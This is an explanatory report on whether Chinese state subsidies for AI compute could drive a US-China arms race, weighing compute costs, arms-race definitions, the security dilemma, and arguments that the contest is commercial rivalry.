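# Chinese state-subsidised AI compute and the prospect of a US-China arms race

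## What compute subsidies and arms races are

State-subsidised AI compute is computing power for artificial intelligence that a government makes cheaper with public money. China's central and local governments subsidise it, and the Chinese companies that use it compete with American ones for customers and technical leadership. Politicians and journalists often call that competition an arms race, after the US-Soviet nuclear build-up during the Cold War. Whether the subsidies could start or intensify such a race depends partly on what the money buys and on how "arms race" is defined.

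### Compute and its cost

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Examples include the H200 from the American company Nvidia and the Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Tens of thousands of these chips may work together in one data centre, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections.

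AI labs, the companies that develop large models, need compute for training and inference. In training, engineers pass text, images and other data through a model and gradually adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve that output. Inference is the calculation a trained model performs each time it answers a user. A lab has to pay for training before it can sell access to the model, while inference costs grow with the number of customers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips, estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference. Research involves a lot of trial and error, and Epoch AI estimates that the final training run made up less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on compute for research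 and development. The same holds for two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. The company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. It owns very little of this hardware. Like its rival Anthropic, it rents from cloud companies, the largest of which run very large data centres and are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the spending of five big American companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Alibaba is a Chinese hyperscaler. Because labs rent, public money can reach them either as a discount on their rental bills or as a subsidy that lowers the cloud companies' costs.

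The owner of a data centre pays mainly for chips, the building and electricity. Staff and water cost little by comparison. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, uses the example of a data centre that can draw 400 megawatts, enough for some 300,000 American homes, and is used for three years. It compares an American version with Nvidia's systems to a Chinese version with Huawei's.

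| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Electricity for three years | just under $0.6 billion | about $0.35 billion |
| Usable computing power for training | about 248,000 petaflops | about 128,000 petaflops |

(A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.) On these figures, the Chinese data centre costs about a third less than the American one, but each unit of computing costs about a third more because Huawei's systems are more expensive and use more power for the same work. The estimate is rough because chip prices are mostly secret, as ChinaTalk warns, and because the calculation spreads the building's full cost over three years, although buildings outlast chips.

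Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt American data centre instead spreads each cost over the life of the asset, giving a total of about $8.5 billion a year. Electricity is roughly 7 percent of that on Epoch's inputs. If the servers last only three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion. An owner would therefore save less from free electricity than from chips that stayed useful for a year or two longer. A power shortage can still delay a data centre, whatever the price of electricity.

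A state can lower the cost of compute in four ways. It can give companies computing vouchers, which are grants that cover part of the bill for rented compute. It can sell data centres electricity below the usual price. It can build data centres itself and rent out the capacity cheaply. And it can support chipmakers with capital, tax relief or guaranteed orders, so that chips cost less or improve faster.

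### What makes a competition an arms race

People who declare an arms race are usually pressing for more spending, criticising whoever is in charge or asking for protection from some danger, according to an essay on AI from CEPA, a Washington think tank. Scholars of war use the term more narrowly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, starts from a definition that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. For Wallace, two or more countries of comparable strength are in an arms race when their rivalry makes their military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time. He considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, normal. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. The usual examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

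This account implies three tests for an arms race: the spending must be for military power, each side's spending must respond to the other's, and both sides must end up paying more without being safer.

Rapid growth in compute spending would not by itself show that there is an arms race. A lab that triples its compute budget in a year is far above Wallace's threshold, but that threshold applies to military budgets. A military purpose is also hard to establish, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank. The same chips can serve both a shopping assistant and a military planner, so an observer has to find out who pays for the chips and who uses them.

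To show that one country is responding to another, one needs some reason to think that it would have spent less if the other had. A rise in both countries' spending is not enough, since both may be spending more because a technology has become profitable, and Wallace excluded growth from such domestic causes.

The requirement that neither side becomes safer is the most open to dispute. It describes how arms races commonly turn out, but it isn't part of Wallace's definition. Charles Glaser, an international relations scholar whose work Scharre discusses, argues that arming can sometimes be rational even when the rival is sure to respond. The requirement still belongs here because much of what people fear when they invoke the Cold War is waste that makes neither side safer.

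Several other kinds of competition can look like an arms race. In a commercial rivalry, companies spend to win customers from one another. Their spending can rise as fast as in any arms race, and some may go bankrupt, but customers get better or cheaper services, and the rivalry need not make any country less secure.

Industrial policy is a government's use of public money and regulation to build up chosen industries at home, which it may want to do even if it has no rival. An example is the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued with five other central bodies, including the education ministry, the health commission and the central bank. The plan describes compute as a "new productive force" and lists uses for it in factories, schools, hospitals, finance, transport and energy.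 It encourages local governments to lower the cost of compute for small companies and research institutes, and it proposes a national network of computing hubs to link the crowded east of the country with the west. It also mentions coordinating "development and security", but that passage is about the security of networks, applications and supply chains. A plan with civilian aims can still add to military strength, so calling it industrial policy does not by itself rule out an arms race.

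Unlike an arms race, which can go on for as long as both sides keep paying for it, a race to make a discovery ends when someone makes it. In AI, that discovery is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Some writers believe that the first country to build AGI, and then something more capable still, could dominate the rest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that this belief could set off an arms race whether or not it is true. They cite a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended pursuing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They judge that China does not yet appear to be racing, but may feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

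### The security dilemma

The standard explanation for how two governments could get into an arms race that neither wants is the security dilemma, which Jervis set out in detail in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority can enforce promises between states, so each looks after its own safety, and much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe. When the others respond, the first state has a new reason to worry.

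Jervis quotes a memo that W. G. Nicholson wrote for the British army in 1903, when Britain ruled India and feared a Russian advance towards it. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, he reasoned, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both did, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would spend "a good deal of money and be no better off". On balance, he favoured building, because even that outcome was better than facing a Russian railway without a British one. A Russian officer could have made the same argument for Russia. Jervis points out that Nicholson left out the possibility that neither country would build.

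Nicholson treats British railways as defensive and Russian ones as offensive. Railways also carry freight in peacetime, so they are a closer parallel to data centres than battleships are.

The dilemma is milder for a state that can safely fall behind for a while, because it can wait to see what its rival does instead of reacting to every ambiguous sign. Jervis gives the American debate over the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters expected a catastrophe if the Soviets got the weapon first. There is a similar disagreement in the AI debate about how much harm a country would suffer from being second, and for how long.

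### Where the two countries stand in December 2026

American companies make the strongest models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis with 368 points. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download and run. The leader among these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that an American model with private weights had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

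These gaps depend on the date and the index used. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a stronger open-weight model appears. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only one American model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on a different Artificial Analysis index in October. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026. All of these comparisons cover only public models, and labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

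People disagree about whether Chinese compute subsidies could, with the two countries this close, lead to a spending race like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some say the subsidies already contribute to an arms race, because cheap compute makes China stronger, or seems to in Washington, so the United States spends more and China responds in turn. Others see the subsidies as part of a commercial rivalry, in which a government helps its companies catch up and companies on both sides spend for profit. Still others worry that China could commit more to the competition than its economy can bear, as the Soviet Union is said to have done. That could happen without an arms race, since a government can pay for data centres that nobody needs even if no rival is building any.

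## The case that Chinese subsidies feed an arms race

The argument starts from the claims that compute largely determines which country has the best AI, and that this country may gain a lasting military and economic lead. A state that pays for compute can keep buying it long after private investors would have given up. The other country then has to spend more too, or stop its rival from getting chips. The rival's government sees being denied chips as an attack on its development and spends still more. If these claims are right, Chinese subsidies could feed an arms race in Wallace's sense even if the officials who hand out computing vouchers only want to help local start-ups.

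American politicians and executives have made most of the argument, and Chinese state media have made the last part. Many of them accept only some of its premises.

### Compute decides who has the best AI

In Senate testimony on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States. China also has talented researchers, but ideas are harder for a government to control than shipments of chips.

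Other people worry about China's lead in electricity. China generated 2.4 times as much as the United States in 2025. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning about an "electron gap" and Elon Musk's prediction that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power. OpenAI and Musk's xAI both need more electricity for their own data centres, so they have a commercial reason to raise this concern.

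A Chinese success with comparatively little compute brought the Soviet satellite Sputnik into the debate. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, cost a small fraction of what OpenAI spent. Liu and Widder (2026) recount in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that a week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips.

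Many in Washington and Silicon Valley were alarmed for a different reason. Steidler, in *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*, quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump, who called it a "wakeup call" for American industry. Chuck Schumer (2025), the leader of the Senate's Democrats, warned in *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate speech on 27 January, that America's competitors would use every opportunity to overtake it. Soon afterwards, in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he said that if America fell behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere", and asked for the investments needed to win.

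Schumer talked about how cheaply DeepSeek had built its model and did not mention Chinese subsidies. A good Chinese model can evidently alarm Washington no matter who paid for the compute, so the episode is weak evidence that subsidies in particular provoke an American response. But it doesn't refute the premise about compute, because if DeepSeek's methods make every chip more productive, the country with more chips gains more from them. According to Liu and Widder, US officials cited R1 to argue for building faster.

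The small size of the American lead is harder to explain. In January 2026 Trump claimed that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, rated this half true, reporting that experts put the lead in models at a few months, although the United States had far more and better chips. If compute largely decided the ranking, we would expect a wider gap.

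One explanation comes from a joint investigation that the US House Select Committee on China, in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November 2026. The committees accuse major Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models and train their own models on them. A lab that copies needs less compute than one that goes first. The premise would therefore still hold for a country that wants to lead, but a country content to stay a few months behind could manage with fewer chips, subsidised or not.

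*Two Loops* (2026), published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, raises a different objection. It argues that open models reduce the compute a country needs to put AI to work. Chinese factories that adopt these models generate industrial data that American labs lack. On this view, China could build an advantage even if controls on training compute succeeded.

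### The best AI brings lasting dominance

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". The government's web page for the plan has the same sentence with "security" in place of "military".

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, argued that the values of the nation that wins the AI race "will dominate AI" (Axios, *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, 2025). In September 2026, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

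None of these statements explains why a lead would last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to do so in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to Rendall and colleagues, he feared that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could make totalitarian rule permanent. He wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" and, if necessary, use part of it for safety work. It could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China might start a war before the United States got that far, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home.

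By late 2026 the argument had moved to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If models could do this without human help, a lead of a few months might grow faster than a rival could catch up. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, describes the disagreement. Anthropic and many China hawks believe the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sees self-improvement as another step in the ordinary development of AI. Rhodium thinks full self-improvement is not yet possible but may be close.

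Cyberattacks are a more immediate concern. The House committees write that in September 2026 an American lab reported on the newest open-weight model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The model could build complete tools for attacking software about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This suggests that, so far, an American lead in this kind of capability lasts for months.

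### State money removes the profit test

Private investors will cover a lab's losses for years if they expect an eventual profit. A government can cover losses for longer because it may care more about security or prestige than about a return. The House committees believe that leading Chinese labs already sustain "heavy losses" with the help of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and "subsidized compute", and charge prices that American developers struggle to match.

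The committees compare this to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. For AI, the damage might begin earlier. If subsidised models take customers away from American labs, those labs will have less revenue to spend on compute, and the US government may feel it has to make up the difference. Taxpayers in both countries would then be paying for a contest that began between companies.

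Chinese commentators also give the state much of the credit. *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan*, an August 2026 article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports on a cluster of large data centres in Inner Mongolia. The industry analyst Ma Jihua told the paper that the government had drawn up a plan and built the backbone of the national computing network, and that private companies had then followed with their own money. Ma called this a "self-reinforcing positive loop". The article also cites an official estimate that building the network will bring 4 trillion yuan (about $593 billion) of new investment between 2026 and 2030, but it does not separate public money from private.

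Companies that invest their own money still have to think about returns. The House committees themselves report that Chinese labs have started to seek returns through new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A lab that plans to recover its losses later has only postponed the need to make a profit. Subsidies may have let labs postpone it for longer than private investors would have allowed, but one would need to see the labs' accounts to know.

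### Washington must match or block

The best-known proposal for matching China predates R1. In the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November, all 12 commissioners asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which they defined as AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The government would give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts. The defence secretary would also give their supplies a "DX rating", which gives orders top priority at American factories. The commission listed this proposal first among its 32 recommendations.

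Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea and is now the commission's vice chair, explained it to Axios (2025) after DeepSeek's release. He said the United States had to be "the first mover" and should assume that China might surprise it at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. Jervis thought that a country with a safe margin could wait and see what its rival did. Kuiken's assumption rules out waiting, and almost nothing that China did or failed to do could be evidence against it.

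Other proposals for matching China are more modest. On the day of the AI Action Plan's release, Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres, which helps private builders without paying for their chips. The House committees' first recommendation is to "build the American alternative" to cheap Chinese open-weight models, which is the closest any American proposal comes to a direct answer to subsidised compute.

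Some would rather block China by keeping chips from it. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the Select Committee on China, told a hearing that the United States must keep "a decisive lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Schumer, a Democrat, made much the same case in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*, a speech against letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, supported both policies in August 2026, calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

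Huang opposes tighter controls. He believes they would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and the United States should keep China dependent on American ones. Nvidia also has a large stake in selling to China, a market Huang has described as a $50 billion opportunity, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Anthropic, which wants the controls, competes with the Chinese labs they would hold back. These interests don't prove either company wrong, but they make both unreliable sources on how urgent the danger is.

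The belief in a race has already affected American AI safety policy. In May 2026 Trump postponed an AI order because he thought it could make the United States less competitive with China. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order asking companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before release, according to a June article on Senator Banks's website (2026).

### Beijing reads the response as hostile

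An arms race also requires China to respond to the United States. Chinese state media often argue that American export controls leave China no choice but to build its own supply. In March 2025 the state news agency Xinhua accused the United States of trying to "strangle" (Liu and Widder's translation) China's industrial development. Xinhua argued that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that export controls could hold Chinese AI back, and that sanctions only forced Chinese companies to innovate on their own.

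Liu and Widder compared how the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek in the months after R1. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a processor with reduced performance that Nvidia designed for sale to China under US export controls. American officials took R1's success as proof that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Xinhua took it as proof that the blockade had failed and that self-reliance worked. Liu and Widder describe a loop in which people use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the spending and restrictions as proof of the race. Engineers on the Chinese forum Zhihu were less triumphant than Xinhua because DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

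Chinese media are also suspicious of the American bodies that call for a response. In August 2026 the news site 观察者网 (Guancha) accused the USCC of hyping a report on China's use of data, in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞*. The headline mocks the commission for visiting China and then clamouring that China has every advantage and "we have to do it too". The article quotes Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology policy, as saying that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder.

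Hostile commentary does not show that rivalry drives Beijing's spending. The USCC itself, in its *2024 Report to Congress*, connects China's subsidies for AI and other high-tech industries to a property collapse, weak consumer demand and a wish for more export earnings. Wallace would not have counted growth from such domestic causes as part of an arms race. Rhodium Group also expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance if Washington muddles along between trade and strict controls, which it thinks the most likely outcome. If China would build its own chips anyway, American policy may have mainly changed how quickly it does so.

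### Who wants the race and who fears it

People who talk about an AI race often agree that it is happening but disagree about whether to speed up. Trump, Cruz and the USCC want the United States to win. Asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but told Axios that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. Trump has been more dismissive. In September 2026 he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, Superville and Tang reported, and a day later attacked a "sick conspiracy" against AI, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026).

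Trump was reacting to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had just called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. But Anthropic also wants stricter controls on chips. Rhodium Group connects the two positions by arguing that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Someone who fears the race can therefore support the restrictions that Beijing sees as hostile.

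Yew and Wen report that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Congress in 2025 that America needed energy "in all forms" to win the race. But in the same year he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. They wrote that it would be "global Russian roulette" if several powers did the same.

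Rendall and colleagues share the fear but are less sure that the race has started. They don't see in AI today the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales.

### Which premises can be checked

Three of the premises are mostly questions of fact. Researchers can compare how much compute labs have with how well their models perform, and see whether chip shortages hold Chinese labs back. They can ask how much of a lab's compute the Chinese state pays for, and whether the lab would buy less without the money. They can check whether either country's spending rises after the other's by more than profits and domestic politics would explain. The last question is the hardest to answer, because both governments announce many things at once and give several reasons for each.

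The claim of lasting dominance is a forecast about AI that nobody has built. Past leads have been short, which is some evidence against it, but those who expect self-improving AI to make a lead last can reply that such AI hasn't arrived yet. Whether Washington must match or block China is partly a question of values, because it depends on how much risk of losing control over AI people would accept to avoid coming second.

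## The case that this is commercial rivalry and not an arms race

People who reject the arms-race label usually accept that the United States and China are rivals in AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of AI, and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that competition is inevitable for now. They object to the idea that both governments are racing for the same goal. The wider case against the label is that Beijing mainly wants AI for its economy, that Chinese companies worry more about one another than about Americans, that much of the talk of a race comes from people who benefit from it, and that neither government behaves as the nuclear powers did. On this view, computing vouchers are more like solar-panel subsidies than weapons orders.

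### What Beijing wants AI for

In April 2026 Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, testified to the House Select Committee on China that Chinese policymakers want AI to "turbocharge a wide range of sectors and services", such as manufacturing, healthcare and education (Chan, 2026). He said they are not aiming for AGI, and made the same point two months later on a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026).

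Official documents mostly support this reading. China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence" but commits to none. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a superhuman mind. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

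An older plan, from 2017, first alarmed Washington with its goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. It set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the industry. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* converts that to about $190 billion and compares it with a commercial forecast of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. The target was somewhat higher than the forecast for China, which is normal for an industrial plan.

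The way China distributes compute is also consistent with commercial rivalry. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report in The Wire China that the government has tried to increase the supply for small and medium-sized companies as well as large ones, and they see no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. A government rushing to build AGI would presumably give its scarce chips to one or two labs.

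One good reply to this argument is Chan's, which attributes the Chinese approach partly to a shortage of chips and capital. Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American hyperscalers planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A government that lacks the chips and money to race for AGI looks much like one that doesn't want to race, but the two would behave differently once chips became plentiful.

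Capacity built to spread AI can also serve other purposes. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes how the Chinese state plans power stations, data centres, domestic chips and university places together. A data centre that runs models for factories can also train a new model, if its chips are good enough. Chan told the committee that China has a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips, and that its military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. President Xi Jinping has called AI "a strategic technology" and in 2018 told officials to occupy "the high ground" in it, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Neither remark is about AGI, but they suggest that his interest in AI extends beyond its use in hospitals and factories.

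A China that cares mainly about AI adoption is not necessarily less of a threat to the United States. R. David Edelman, a former Obama official who appeared with Chan on the Brookings podcast, said that the spread of AI through an economy is "where the power actually lies".

The diffusion reading works best as an argument against the claim that China is racing to make a discovery. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) make the related argument that competition in AI has no finish line, so nobody can win it in any lasting sense. But an arms race doesn't need a finish line. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and one to bring it into the economy. Beijing could compete hard in both of those races even if it were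 indifferent to AGI.

### Chinese companies against one another

*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) argues that market forces have done as much as the state to drive China's rise in AI, though many people in Washington assume that China's AI companies are carrying out Beijing's plan. The result is what Chinese commentators call *neijuan*, or involution, which is competition so fierce that it destroys profits across the industry.

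In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, and the cuts were ruinous for medium-sized companies. Two years later DeepSeek announced a permanent 75 percent cut to the price of its newest model. The companies also offer millions to hire one another's researchers, who all work within a two-hour flight of each other.

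Local governments compete too. Lin writes that more than 30 provincial governments are backing AI companies, each hoping to take credit for the next DeepSeek. Some support companies based in other provinces. Anhui's AI plan cites regional competition as the reason for its investments, not national security or directives from Beijing. The plan is the most useful evidence in the essay for judging whether subsidies are part of an arms race. Rivalry with neighbouring provinces is one of the domestic causes that Wallace excluded. Knowing how many other provinces' plans are like Anhui's would be even more useful.

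The price wars may also explain the low prices that the House committees blame on state support. A company that cuts its price by 99 percent may be trying to win customers from Alibaba rather than OpenAI. Both explanations can be true, because subsidised compute helps a company survive a price war for longer.

The situation in the United States is similar. Chan said on the Brookings podcast that American labs' race with one another to reach AGI drives their huge spending on compute. Edelman guessed that Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon together generate more spare cash than the Chinese Communist Party can put into AI. If both are right, much American spending would probably go ahead even if China had no AI industry.

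A contest between companies is also less likely to have a permanent winner. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI products have few network effects: a model does not become much more useful to one customer when others use it. Customers can therefore switch to whatever is cheaper or more convenient. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares an economic AI race to a race for oil rather than nuclear weapons, though countries have gone to war over oil.

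The best reply to Lin is that fierce competition at home can speed up a national effort. Yu quotes an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", and calls the result "managed pluralism". The central government chooses the industries in which provinces and companies compete, and it protects domestic chipmakers with tax breaks, procurement rules and informal pressure on state-linked data centres to stop using Nvidia's products. American Affairs likewise treats the relations between provinces and Beijing as part of a national industrial policy that has no equivalent in the United States. Backing dozens of rival companies wastes money, but it may be how China finds the few that can compete abroad. American arms manufacturers also compete with one another for contracts, and their products are still military.

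Involution, the intense domestic competition that erodes profits, helps explain why Chinese companies and provinces spend so much. But Washington reacts to the models, as it did to DeepSeek's R1, whatever their makers' motives.

### Who gains from talk of a race

In "The most dangerous fiction", a 2026 book chapter on the AI race, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing towards superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar point, that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win".

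With three co-authors, Ó hÉigeartaigh then traced how technology companies had used the story, in an April 2026 paper called "When the chips are down". Transformer gives many of the examples:

- In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.
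- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

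OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, in support of policies ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules. People have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Officials under President Biden, fearing that China would reach AGI first, restricted chip exports. Under Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks agreed with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. If people can cite the same race to justify both withholding chips and selling them, the race does not explain either decision very well.

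Liu and Widder find a similar circularity in the belief that better AI always needs more compute. People fund data centres because of that belief, then point to the data centres as evidence for it. R1 might have weakened the belief, but neither government gave up on scale. Users of the American forum Reddit discussed DeepSeek's Nvidia chips mostly in terms of Nvidia's share price.

A claim can be true even if people gain from it. Altman might have been wrong about China in 2017 and right to worry later. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. It also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research organisations that the article names as influences on Biden's policy. The critique is persuasive mainly because the rhetoric is so unlike what Chinese plans contain, so it depends on the diffusion reading.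 Edelman, who largely shares that reading, doubts that the race is an American invention. He said on the Brookings podcast that American politicians use the idea more as a tool, while it is "more baked into the dynamic in China".

Even a false belief that the US and China are in an arms race could start a real one, just as a false rumour about a bank can make its customers withdraw their money. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition" and think it can set off a security dilemma. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction of a race dangerous partly for this reason.

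There are hints that this has begun. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published its AI Action Plan, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety measures, according to Transformer. Edelman wondered on the Brookings podcast whether American restrictions had also strengthened the nationalists in Beijing who wanted a fully domestic chip industry, but said "we may never know".

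### Missing secrecy

Rendall and colleagues write that China does not obviously talk or behave, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. For the comparison with the nuclear race, they draw on *Against racing to AGI* (2025), in which two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and that many of the best models had open weights. The pair thought all of this would be quite unlikely in a real race.

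The two industries also depend on each other's products. Chan reports that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, and said on the Brookings podcast that Chinese developers love using Anthropic's Claude. Chan also reports that Chinese labs publish detailed technical reports along with their models' weights. Rivals in an arms race, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, would be unlikely to share weapons designs this openly.

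Ideas also spread when companies try to keep them secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, without explaining much about how it worked. Competitors could still see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country that speeds up may cause its rival to speed up too. They name two exceptions, stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. The leaders in both have stayed ahead for decades because success depends on factories, capital and practical skill, which are harder to copy than ideas.

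The second exception weakens the argument, because compute depends on those machines. The United States has restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has since loosened these limits, but Chan told Congress that the most advanced American chips were still off limits in April 2026. The comparison with the nuclear race is therefore more reassuring about models and researchers than about compute.

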